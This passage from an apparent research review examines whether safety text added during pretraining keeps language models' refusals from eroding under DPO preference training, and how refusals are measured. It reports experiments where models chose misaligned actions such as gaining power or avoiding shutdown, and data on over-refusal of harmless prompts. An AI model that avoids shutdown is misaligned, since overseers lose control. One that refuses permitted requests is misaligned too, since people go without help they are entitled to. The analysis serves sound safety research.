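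Repeating some of the safety examples worked much better. When Minder and colleagues mixed 3,000 of them into the chemistry data, compliance returned to about 2% in every model. The closest equivalent in DPO would be adding pairs that reward refusals, but earlier experiments with such mixtures had conflicting results.

### Why early exposure could make a behaviour last

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* offers a mathematical explanation for this kind of protection. Its experiments use models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. The researchers mixed music or instruction data into pretraining, trained each model further on the same data, and then fine-tuned it on a different subject. They measured how well the model still predicted the earlier data.

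In one comparison, moving some of the music data from the second stage into pretraining made the model worse at music right after the second stage but better after the final stage. Extra exposure cannot explain the benefit, because every model saw the music data exactly once in total.

The explanation uses a linear network with two layers. Consider one feature of the input. The network multiplies it by $a$ in the first layer and $b$ in the second, and the correct overall multiplier is $s$. If $v$ measures how much the feature varies in the training data, gradient descent changes the two numbers at the rates

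$$\dot a = v\,(s-ab)\,b, \qquad \dot b = v\,(s-ab)\,a.$$

Suppose only the music data contains this feature. Ordinary pretraining then has $v = 0$, so $a$ and $b$ stay near zero. When music training begins, both still change very slowly, because each one's rate of change is multiplied by the other. The network learns the music mainly by changing features it also uses for other subjects, and later training on chemistry overwrites those changes.

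If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pretraining data is music, $v$ is about $\alpha$ and the feature initially grows at a rate of about $\alpha s$. Even a small fraction can be enough if $s$ is large. The network then has a feature specific to music, and training on chemistry data does not change it because $v$ is zero again.

If this theory applies to refusals, safety text would create features that ordinary preference pairs rarely use. But the theory does not fit Lu and colleagues' order test, in which training on web text after the safety text removed the protection. A feature that web text never uses should have survived. The theory may be too simple here, because real models are not linear and web text contains some harmful material. The experiments also tested only supervised fine-tuning in the last stage, not preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

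*The Finetuner's Fallacy* is less relevant because its training stops one stage earlier, at fine-tuning, so it doesn't test whether specialised knowledge lasts through further training. The researchers pretrained models with about a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, up to 5% of which came from a 300-million-token collection of chemistry, music or mathematical proofs. They then fine-tuned each model on the same collection. Including the collection in pretraining reduced the final prediction loss on that subject by 0.8% to 2.0%, and the models forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning.

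### Misalignment scores before and after DPO

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to ordinary chat training because its models went through both SFT and DPO. The models have 6.9 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained on 50 billion. For one model, the researchers added machine-written articles, stories and papers about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. This text made up about 1% of the data in both pretraining and midtraining.

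The test gives the model a scenario and two possible actions, one of which serves a goal such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the model trained without the added text chose this misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with it. A model trained on data with most discussion of AI removed chose it 31% of the time.

They had written the added documents around these same scenarios, so the model might have learned the answers from them. But the improvement was just as large on a second set of questions for which they wrote no documents, where the rate dropped from 40% to 6%.

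All the models then went through SFT on Olmo 3's data, including about 150,000 safety examples, and DPO on 270,000 pairs, including 26,000 about safety. With a prompt asking them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model without added text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with added text 9%. The gap narrowed from 36 to 25 points, although the prompt may account for some of the narrowing.

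This supports the idea that the effects of pretraining text can last through DPO. It does not show that the text protects a behaviour from DPO, for three reasons. The models already differed greatly before post-training. The DPO data included safety pairs, so this stage could teach good behaviour as well as weaken it. The main comparison also treats SFT and DPO as one step, so it cannot separate their effects.

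Fiction about friendly AI companions had much less effect than documents about specific high-stakes choices. The added text did not help prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, so it is unknown how much the results vary by chance between runs.

### A small share of conflicting examples

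Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter sets rules for choosing each crew based on skill and fairness, regardless of price, whereas a dispatcher who cared only about profit would pick the cheapest crew.

The researchers trained the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. After general instruction tuning, they gave it 8,192 examples of assignments in which the charter's crew was also the cheapest. On test voyages where that crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, this fell to 13%.

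Both versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so asking them about their principles would not have revealed the difference in their behaviour.

The closest equivalent in preference training would be a dataset where a few per cent of pairs penalise justified refusals. But the charter experiment is a harder test than Lu and colleagues' in one respect, because its unedited assignment examples never showed the charter taking priority over profit, whereas Lu and colleagues' SFT data directly taught the models to refuse. When the examples did show this priority, the models followed the charter rules demonstrated almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

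The documents helped more with rules that the examples left out. GLM-4.5-Air trained on the documents followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated text. The benefit was smaller when the documents described these rules without showing anyone applying them.

The results also depended on the kind of later training. In a 26-billion-parameter model, Baines and colleagues report that the uplift in charter-following was 34% after supervised training but only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. By contrast, the safety text in Lu and colleagues' experiment protected refusals under both DPO and reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues used mostly one run per condition and a single fictional world for their main tests, so their percentages may not carry over to other behaviours.

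*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Li, Wichers and colleagues, trained models on documents about desired behaviour at the same point, between pretraining and fine-tuning. According to Baines and colleagues, it found that such documents can change what a model learns from examples that fit more than one motive. This finding is about how a model generalises from its training, not how long a behaviour lasts.

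Baines and colleagues also describe two conflicting results. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that some benefits of similar documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear when they trained models to reason.

### Early, late or throughout

Several of these studies support adding text early, while Lu and colleagues' order test supports adding it last. Most of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "early".

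| Study | Timings compared | Was the amount of added text equal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | First or last in a window of a billion tokens | Yes | Last protected refusals better |
| Minder and colleagues | Throughout pretraining, or only near its end | Yes | Throughout was better for values; late was as good or better against jailbreaks |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Throughout, or only in the last 1% | No, about ten times more throughout | 13.2% or 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training |
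| *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* | From 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through | No, less with a later start | 20% was best after mathematics training, with ordinary decoding |

In the last three studies, the text introduced early kept appearing until the end of pretraining. Only Lu and colleagues stopped adding it and then continued with ordinary text. Their result is therefore compatible with the others, because a model may need to see safety text near the end of pretraining and may also benefit from seeing it earlier.

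The effect also depends on the behaviour. In Minder and colleagues' larger model, adding the comments throughout reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by 19 points more than adding them only near the end, but it had no such advantage against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. They suggest that recent exposure may strengthen the refusals a model learns in SFT. When they removed the direction associated with refusal from the models' hidden states, refusals broke down in every model, but the models that had seen the comments throughout still had the best scores for values. Refusals may be a shallower behaviour that depends more on recent training.

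The size of the collection could matter too. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* reports that starting to add specialised text early works well when there is a lot of it, but that starting later is better when there is little. Lu and colleagues' collection of safety text was small, which may have favoured adding it late.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used the same rewritten text and model size as Maini and colleagues. Its 20% result is hard to interpret because starting later also meant using less safety text. But more text did not always make the model safer, so the amount of text cannot fully explain the result.

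The same study tested how easily a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text using the models' hidden states. Separation was best in the models trained on the safety text from the start, but these were not the most robust after mathematics training with ordinary decoding. This is some evidence against the idea that safety text protects refusals by making harmful requests more distinct in the model's hidden states.

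A direct test would train three copies of a model on the same safety text, the first early in pretraining, the second throughout and the third at the end, and then count each copy's refusals before and after DPO. The first copy would need to train on a lot of ordinary text after the safety text.

### How close each study comes to the refusal experiment

The table compares the studies on the features that matter most for refusal erosion under DPO.

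| Study | Was refusal the outcome? | Were models matched before the last stage? | Was the last stage DPO? | More than one preference dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, closely in OLMo 2 | Yes, with reinforcement learning as a second test | Yes, UltraFeedback and Arena votes |
| Maini and colleagues | Nearly: compliance with harmful requests | Roughly | No, SFT on mathematics | None used |
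| *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* | Nearly: compliance with harmful requests | No | No, SFT on mathematics | None used |
| Minder and colleagues | Partly: compliance with harmful requests, and values | Yes, on direct harmful requests | No, SFT on chemistry | None used |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | No, choices in scenarios | No | Yes, after SFT | No, one mixture |
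| *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* | No, prediction loss | Yes, in the main comparison | No, SFT on another subject | None used |
| *The Finetuner's Fallacy* | No, prediction loss | No | No, SFT on the same subject | None used |
| Baines and colleagues | No, choices between crews | The same starting model for both sets of examples | No, SFT or reinforcement learning | None used |

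Of these studies, only Lu and colleagues' experiment measured refusals before and after DPO in matched models. The other studies make it more plausible that pretraining text can affect what later training removes, but they cannot confirm the size of the protection or show that it holds across preference datasets.

Researchers could fill part of this gap without pretraining new models. *Alignment Pretraining* and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* have released models that differ mainly in the text added to pretraining. Researchers could give these models the same SFT, check that their refusal rates match, and then run DPO on several datasets. This would test the idea on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

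## Whether a measured refusal is a real and useful one

In most of these experiments, a program classifies each answer as a refusal or not. A model could therefore seem to keep its refusals because it apologises before complying, or because it refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Lu and colleagues' count of refusals is well supported by a second detector. It is much less clear that the extra refusals made their OLMo 2 model trained on safety text any safer, because it also kept more of its refusals on a test set meant to contain only harmless requests.

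### How programs detect refusals

*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing chatbots, describes three common methods for detecting refusals. Phrase matching searches an answer for stock wording such as "I cannot". A trained classifier is a smaller model that has learned from labelled examples to recognise refusals. A language-model judge is a general chat model that labels answers by following written instructions.

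All three can make mistakes. Suppose a bookshop trains its assistant never to reveal the ending of a mystery novel, and a customer asks who did it. Here are some possible replies:

| Reply | Stock refusal phrase? | Withholds the ending? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't reveal endings." | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm sorry to spoil it, but the gardener did it." | Yes | No |
| "That's a pleasure to save for the last page." | No | Yes |
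| "I can't name the culprit, but look closely at who keeps the roses." | Yes | Partly |
| "Which edition are you reading?" | No | So far |
| "Here is a summary that stops before the final chapter." | No | Yes |

Phrase matching wrongly counts the second reply as a refusal because it contains an apology, and misses the third because it declines indirectly. The choice of phrases also matters. The list in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) counts any answer that opens with "no," as a refusal, so it would count "No, it ends with a wedding" as one even when the question was "Is the ending sad?"

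Phrase matching can miss many indirect refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. Of the answers the list flagged, 93.0% were refusals, but it flagged only 53 of the 94 refusals.

A classifier can recognise indirect wording but has trouble with replies like the question about the edition. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collected answers to all 450 XSTest prompts, and three of the researchers labelled them. Where all three agreed, the classifier WildGuard matched their label on 96.3% of answers, and phrase matching did so on 90.0%. The three researchers disagreed on about 11% of the answers. In some of these, the model asked for more information, and in others it said it could not help and then partly helped. WildGuard tended to classify such answers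 as refusals.

A judge's labels depend on its instructions. The last reply in the table offers a safe substitute for what the customer wanted. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer to a harmful request as a refusal if it stays on topic but leaves out the usable details. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gave its judges a separate category for safe compliance, which could include the same answer. Two studies could therefore report different refusal rates for identical answers without either judge making a mistake.

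### What recent models do when they decline

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by labelling each answer according to how much of the requested content it provides, even if it says it is refusing. The labels are full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance, so an answer that declines and then provides everything the user asked for counts as full compliance. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, agreed with the human labels on 95 of 100 answers.

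Each of 16 models received 200 harmful prompts. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partly in 4% and declined in 77%. A safety filter blocked most of the remaining requests. In 39% of the refusals, the model also provided a safer alternative.

OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in between 0% and 4%. A phrase list that relies on apologies would now miss many refusals by these companies' models. About 90% of refusals in the study were explicit, so an updated list could catch most of them.

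*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses more detailed labels, which record whether the model began giving the requested content before it declined, and whether the whole answer provides none of that content, a substitute, part of it or all of it. Researchers could use such labels to tell whether DPO turns refusals into full answers or only partial ones.

### Checking the phrase list against WildGuard

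Lu and colleagues checked their ten-phrase list against WildGuard by running both on new answers from the web-text and safety-text models, before and after DPO. The two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of answers. The table shows the protection each method measured.

| Test set | Protection, phrase matching (points) | Protection, WildGuard (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| BeaverTails, without overlapping prompts | 5.6 | 4.9 |
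| XSTest, unsafe part | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| OR-Bench-Toxic | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 13.5 | 12.8 |
| Average | 9.3 | 8.2 |

The safety-text model lost fewer refusals on every test set with either method, so the protection is not an artefact of the phrase list. Responses that apologise and then comply cannot explain it either, because the list's false-positive rate differed by at most 0.7 points between the two models.

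The AdvBench result is weaker than the others. The protection measured there with WildGuard was less than half that measured with the phrase list, and 1.4 points is no larger than the usual disagreement between the two methods.

The averages are also hard to interpret because they include OR-Bench-Hard, where most refusals are supposed to be mistakes. On the three test sets in the main experiment, protection in this check averaged 7.3 points with phrase matching and 6.2 with WildGuard.

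Agreement of 97% to 99% is unusually high. In Joad and colleagues' test, WildGuard and phrase matching agreed on only 83.6% of answers. One likely reason is that Lu and colleagues' models all learned to refuse from the same SFT examples, so they probably refused in a few stock phrases. The check therefore supports using the phrase list for these models, but not for models with more varied refusals. The two methods could also make some of the same errors. Human labels for a few hundred answers would help find them, especially for prompts that one model refused and the other did not.

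### The safety-text model also kept refusing harmless prompts

The main objection to calling the effect "safety" is the result on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe or borderline prompts that models often refuse. Protection was 13.5 points there, the highest of the five test sets, and 11.3 on OR-Bench-Toxic, the harmful part of the same benchmark. The safety text therefore preserved mistaken refusals about as well as justified ones. Lu and colleagues accept this and describe the effect as a broad shift towards refusing, not a better ability to pick out harmful requests.

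Other research makes a broad shift plausible. Kim and Kumar (2026) note in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that safety training often also makes models refuse harmless requests more often. Joad and colleagues found 11 directions in a model's hidden states, each associated with a different kind of refusal. Shifting the hidden states along any of these directions made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

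One possible defence is that many of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts are actually harmful. *DDOR* (2026), which presents a method for finding the words that trigger needless refusals, had three experts label 150 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard and 150 from OR-Bench-Toxic. Its error rates imply that the experts considered 56 (37%) of the 150 supposedly safe prompts harmful. One was a request for ways to make illicit funds look legitimate. The study may be biased against OR-Bench because it proposes a rival way to filter prompts, but the mislabelling would still matter if the true rate were somewhat lower than 37%.

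Mislabelled prompts still cannot explain the average protection of 13.5 points. If 37% of the whole set is harmful and the safety text protected only refusals of those prompts, protection on them would have to be about 36 points to produce that average. Protection was less than half that on every harmful test set. If protection on the mislabelled prompts was the same as on OR-Bench-Toxic, protection on the truly harmless prompts would be about 15 points.

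### Telling better judgement from a habit of refusing

Researchers can separate the two by testing each model on harmful and harmless prompts together. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, do this with signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how people tell a signal from noise. Let $H$ be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. The method calculates

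$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84 and 20% into −0.84. A higher $d'$ means the model separates harmful from harmless prompts better. The value $c$ is the threshold for refusing, which *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares to the height of a bar. With a lower $c$, the model refuses more of both harmful and harmless prompts.

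Suppose that three models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |

Models B and C both refuse 20 more harmful prompts than A, so a test with only harmful prompts would show the same improvement for both. But B also refuses 20 more harmless prompts, so only C is better than A at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

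Gupta and Tanwisuth used these measures to study how system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, affected 13 models. Instructions that emphasised refusing gave an average $c$ of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for instructions that emphasised answering. Across all instruction types, the effect on $d'$ was much smaller and less consistent. A higher refusal rate on harmful prompts is therefore weak evidence of better judgement.

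A high refusal rate does not guarantee that a model is safe. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones ($r = -0.03$). On OR-Bench, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B had rates of 0.8% and 0.2%. A model can therefore largely avoid harmful answers without refusing many harmless prompts.

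The best prompts for this comparison are harmful and harmless ones with similar wording, because then a model cannot score well just by reacting to alarming words. XSTest has both kinds, but Lu and colleagues' main results use only the unsafe prompts, where protection was largest. Running the 250 safe prompts through the same checkpoints would take little compute and would show how often the models refuse harmless requests.

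### No extra over-refusal in Pythia

The results for Pythia are more favourable to the safety text. After DPO, the safety-text model refused 69.1% of harmful prompts and the web-text model 59.0%, but they refused almost the same share of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard (37.7% and 37.8%). This gives a $d'$ of about 0.81 for the safety-text model and 0.54 for the web-text model. These values are rough because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different benchmarks, but they suggest that the safety-text model is better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, and not just more likely to refuse.

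Over-refusal was also similar in OLMo 2 when Lu and colleagues lowered the DPO learning rate. The safety-text model refused 51.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts and the web-text model refused 50.4%. This is weaker evidence for the safety text, because the two models' final refusal rates on harmful prompts were also close. At the lower learning rate, the safety text may have had little effect on either harmful-prompt refusals or over-refusal.

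It is unclear why the two model families differ. Lu and colleagues trained each pretraining window only once per family, so chance could partly explain the difference. Repeating the window training with several seeds and measuring both kinds of refusal before and after DPO would show whether the over-refusal in OLMo 2 is typical.

### Did the remaining refusals prevent harmful answers?

A refusal is useful for safety only if the model would otherwise have written something harmful. Lu and colleagues also used WildGuard to classify answers as harmful or harmless, and found at most a weak difference between the web-text and safety-text models. One plausible reason is that models with a billion parameters often give vague or incorrect answers, so a model that stops refusing a request for malware may produce code that does not work.

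Automatic ratings of harm are also less reliable than those of refusal. *Blind Refusal* (2026) compared a language-model judge with two human raters on 200 cases, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge's kappa with the two raters was 0.89 and 0.93 on whether the model had helped, deflected or refused, but only 0.56 and 0.50 on harm, because the judge flagged harm too often.

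Al Hasan and Biswas similarly found that two judges from different model families gave almost perfectly correlated estimates of over-refusal across models and benchmarks ($r = 0.99$), but much less correlated estimates of harmful compliance ($r = 0.36$). One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, about ten times as high.

A real reduction in harm could therefore be hard to detect in Lu and colleagues' experiment. But the evidence so far shows only that the safety-text model refused more often after DPO. Experiments that measured harmful answers directly, such as Bhalla and colleagues' filtering of the Dolci preference pairs, give stronger evidence about safety. A larger version of the pretraining experiment should measure both refusals and harmful answers, in a model capable enough for its harmful answers to be dangerous.

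### Test prompts that also appear in the safety text

A model might keep refusing a test prompt because it saw that prompt in pretraining. The test would then measure memory instead of a general tendency to refuse. This risk is greatest for BeaverTails, where 196 of the 1,000 prompts also appear in the safety text's sources, compared with 2 of 520 for AdvBench and 3 of 200 for the unsafe part of XSTest.

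The overlap is too small to explain the protection on AdvBench or XSTest. Even if the web-text model lost its refusals on all the overlapping prompts and the safety-text model kept every one, this would add only 0.4 points of protection on AdvBench and 1.5 on XSTest, compared with 3.3 and 16.2 in the main results.

Removing the BeaverTails prompts shared with the safety text solves most of the overlap problem, and the safety-text model still had 5.2 points of protection on the remaining 804 prompts. Those prompts come from the same dataset as the safety text, so they may still resemble it in subject and style. AdvBench and XSTest are therefore better tests of whether the protection extends to unfamiliar requests. Any overlap with the SFT data matters less because both models received the same SFT examples.

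### Refusal rates close to 100%

Test sets that are too easy can hide differences between models. For example, both fully pretrained OLMo 2 models still refused nearly all AdvBench prompts after DPO, so AdvBench could not have shown a benefit from the safety text.

A ceiling also distorts comparisons between test sets. Suppose that DPO lowers $z(H)$ by 0.5 on each of two sets. A refusal rate that started at 99% on one set would fall by 2.4 points to 96.6%, while a rate that started at 80% on the other would fall by 16.6 points to 63.4%. Protection might therefore be smaller on AdvBench than on XSTest partly because AdvBench's prompts are more blatantly harmful and easier to refuse.

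Percentage-point changes on OR-Bench are also hard to compare. If the models refused nearly all the toxic prompts at first, 11.3 points of protection on those prompts could be a larger change than 13.5 points on OR-Bench-Hard. Reporting $d'$ before and after DPO would be better than comparing percentage points, although even $d'$ becomes unreliable when a model is only a few answers short of 100%.

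Harder prompts and more than one answer per prompt would both help. Lu and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer. A prompt that the model would refuse in almost every random sample can then count the same as one that it would refuse only slightly more than half the time. Sampling many answers to each prompt could reveal refusals that DPO had weakened but not removed.

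### Answers cut off after 64 tokens

The main experiment stopped each answer after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. That is enough to catch a refusal in the opening sentence, but it can cut off what follows. An answer that apologises, explains the risks and then complies would look like a refusal, and one that starts to comply but declines in its second paragraph would look like compliance.

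Lu and colleagues raised the limit to 256 tokens in the check against WildGuard, to give the classifier more of each answer. The protection remained, so the shorter limit probably did not create it. On XSTest, phrase matching put the protection at 13.2 points instead of 16.2, but the answers came from a separate run, so the limit may not be the only reason for the difference.

Longer answers matter even more for judging harm. Fifty words are rarely enough for a working program or a full set of instructions, so a classifier given only the shorter answers could miss much of the harm that a refusal would have prevented.

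## Does the protection hold on a second preference dataset, and what would prove it?

Lu and colleagues repeated their DPO experiment with Chatbot Arena votes instead of UltraFeedback, and the safety-text model again lost fewer refusals than the web-text model. The difference was 2.3 points, compared with 8.2 for UltraFeedback. But the Arena run was much shorter, so the two results do not show how much the protection depends on the preference data.

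### The repeat on Chatbot Arena votes

The researchers started from the same SFT checkpoints and kept the same training settings. The Arena data contained about 20,000 usable pairs from single-turn conversations. One pass through these took roughly 160 steps, compared with 469 for 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows averages over three seeds, in percentage points, and excludes the BeaverTails prompts that overlap with the safety text.

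| Test set | Erosion with Arena, web text | Erosion with Arena, safety text | Protection with Arena | Protection with UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 10.2 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 15.5 | 11.7 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| Average | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 8.2 |

The safety-text model lost fewer refusals on all three test sets, and the average protection varied little between seeds (standard deviation 0.4 points). AdvBench provides almost no further evidence of protection, since a 0.6-point difference on 520 prompts is about three prompts.

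The small difference between the models after SFT matters more here than it did with UltraFeedback. The web-text model's refusal rate fell from 89.5% to 80.4%, and the safety-text model's fell from 88.2% to 81.4%, so they ended only one point apart. If training on Arena votes brought both models to the same final rate, the web-text model would lose 1.3 points more because it started higher. That could account for more than half of the 2.3-point protection here, but only about a sixth of the protection with UltraFeedback.

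The second result is also not fully independent of the first. If one of the SFT checkpoints happened to be unusually resistant to losing refusals, it would probably lose fewer of them on both datasets.

### A quarter of the loss on both datasets

In percentage points, protection was almost four times as large with UltraFeedback, but it looks much more similar across the two datasets as a share of the web-text model's erosion. Lu and colleagues do not report this share, which is protection divided by erosion.

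| Test set | Share with UltraFeedback | Share with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 38% |
| BeaverTails | 16% | 25% |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 31% | 25% |
| Average | 25% | 25% |

The results could mean that the safety text cuts the loss of refusals by about a quarter, whether the loss is large or small. They are evidence against the safety text saving a fixed number of points. If it always saved 8.2 points, the safety-text model would have lost less than one point in the Arena run, but it lost 6.8.

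The match between the averages is still only suggestive. It arises partly because the share is higher with Arena on AdvBench and BeaverTails but lower on XSTest, and these differences cancel out. There are also only three seeds, so the uncertainty is large. Treating them as a random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 36% for the Arena share and 19% to 32% for the UltraFeedback share. These intervals don't account for any chance variation in pretraining.

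The safety text also prevented a much larger share of the loss in other experiments by the same researchers. In Pythia, it prevented 58% of the web-text model's loss. In the OLMo 2 models, it prevented 64% of the loss from training on greatest common divisors and 42% of the loss from training on Countdown. The one-quarter share might hold for one model under one DPO recipe, but it doesn't hold in general.

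### Why did Arena votes remove fewer refusals?

The web-text model lost 9.1 points with Arena and 32.2 with UltraFeedback. One might expect Arena's votes to remove more refusals than UltraFeedback's labels, because Arena voters strongly penalise refusals. Ivison and colleagues did find a larger loss with Arena in a 13-billion-parameter model, whose safety score fell by 24.5 points with the 2023 Arena data and barely changed with UltraFeedback.

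Lu and colleagues probably used the same Arena votes as Ivison and colleagues, who had 20,465 pairs after removing ties and longer conversations from the 2023 release. Lu and colleagues' UltraFeedback run covered 60,000 pairs in 469 steps, or about 128 pairs per step. At that batch size, 20,465 pairs take 160 steps, the length of their Arena run.

The simplest explanation for the smaller loss is that the Arena run was about a third as long. Per step, the web-text model lost 0.057 points with Arena and 0.069 with UltraFeedback. If the loss grew linearly, 160 steps of UltraFeedback would have removed 11 points, not far above the 9.1 that 160 steps of Arena removed. But the loss may not be linear, and the learning rate schedule may have differed in the shorter run.

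Dose could also help explain why Arena data did so much more damage in the 13-billion-parameter model. Ivison and colleagues made three passes through the data with a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of Lu and colleagues' value. Their model could therefore move much further from its starting point. But dose does not explain why Arena did more harm than UltraFeedback in their experiment, because the UltraFeedback run contained three times as many pairs. Their scoring of XSTest may have missed some of the refusals lost with UltraFeedback.

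One possible but untested explanation for both results is that a short, gentle run mostly weakens refusals the way any further training does, and the voters' dislike of refusals shows up only after stronger training.

The audit by Movva and colleagues, which found the 31-point penalty for refusing, used two data releases later than the 2023 one. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), from LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site, describes the 2023 release. It holds 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023, with answers from 20 models. Those models may have refused less often than later ones, or in different ways. The voters also changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* describes them as a large and changing public.

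A lack of offensive material is a less likely explanation. LMSYS left many offensive conversations in the release and warned developers to filter the data before training chat models on it. The number of pairs in the Arena run suggests that Lu and colleagues filtered out few or none of these conversations.

Few Arena pairs directly penalise a refusal. In the 2024 release that Pasch studied, ethical refusals lost about 4% of the comparisons that had a winner and won about 0.6%. At the same rates, the Arena run would have included about 800 pairs that penalised an ethical refusal, or about five in each batch of 128, and about 125 that favoured one. No one has published the equivalent count for UltraFeedback, which could contain more such pairs in total because it is larger.

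Language may also matter, because votes on non-English conversations might affect refusals of English test prompts less than votes on English ones do. Chiang and colleagues report that 23% of Arena conversations up to January 2024 were in languages other than English.

Dose, release and prompt mix all differ between the Arena and UltraFeedback runs, so comparing the runs cannot show which of the three matters. Prompt mix would be fairly easy to test separately, because LMSYS tagged the Arena conversations using its own toxicity detector and OpenAI's moderation tool. Researchers could train one model on a sample that includes the flagged conversations and another on a sample of the same size without them.

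### Seven controls

A convincing test of whether the protection generalises needs controls for the preference data and for pretraining.

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of pairs and steps, and equal distance from the reference model | One dataset removes more refusals only because the model receives more training |
| Human and AI labels on the same pairs | The prompts and answers cause the difference, and the judge does not matter |
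| Random labels | Any further training on these texts removes refusals, whichever answers win |
| Labels changed so that refusals win | The safety text makes refusals harder to change in either direction |
| Every pretraining window combined with every preference dataset | Some windows protect refusals only under UltraFeedback |
| Repeated training of each window | A chance difference between two pretraining runs produced the protection |
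| Equivalence tests after SFT | The models already differed before DPO |

### Matching the training dose

The easiest first step is to repeat the DPO run on about 20,000 pairs drawn from UltraFeedback, with the same number of steps and learning-rate schedule as the Arena run. Ivison and colleagues similarly cut three large datasets to the size of UltraFeedback. Lu and colleagues could get a rough answer sooner from their saved DPO checkpoints, by checking the refusal rates near step 160 of the UltraFeedback run.

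Some preference pairs change a model more than others, so training on equal numbers of pairs from two datasets can still change the model by different amounts. Researchers should therefore also compare the datasets at points in training where the model has moved equally far from its reference model.

The distance between the two models' parameters looks like a poor measure for this. In both the web-text and safety-text models, Lu and colleagues found a relative change of $1.656\times10^{-3}$ after 200 steps and about $1.667\times10^{-3}$ after all 469. If we take these figures at face value, DPO had almost stopped changing the parameters before the run was half over.

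Rounding could explain these numbers. Bfloat16, a number format common in model training, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Rounding a typical set of parameters to it shifts them by about $1.66\times10^{-3}$ of their size, which is almost exactly the measured distance. If the researchers stored the SFT checkpoint at higher precision than the DPO checkpoints, most of the apparent movement could be rounding. DPO did affect both models, since their outputs changed, but the parameter distances would then be a poor measure of how much.

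KL divergence between the outputs of the trained model and the reference model is a better measure. Researchers should calculate it on a fixed set of prompts from outside the preference datasets, since a model usually changes most on prompts like those it trained on.

The researchers also need to decide which model sets the stopping point. A sensible rule is to find the step at which each dataset has moved the web-text model by the chosen amount, then train the safety-text model on that dataset for the same number of steps. If the safety text protects refusals by making the model change less overall, stopping each model separately at the same distance would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

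### Changing only the labels

To test the effect of the judge, researchers could have an AI model rejudge the Arena pairs. The model should have to pick a winner in every pair, so that both versions of the dataset contain the same pairs.

Most labels would stay the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong AI judges agree with people more than 80% of the time. The labels should differ more on refusals, because Pasch found that GPT-4o was much more lenient towards ethical refusals than Arena users. If the two versions still erode refusals equally, the votes on refusals matter less than the audits suggest.

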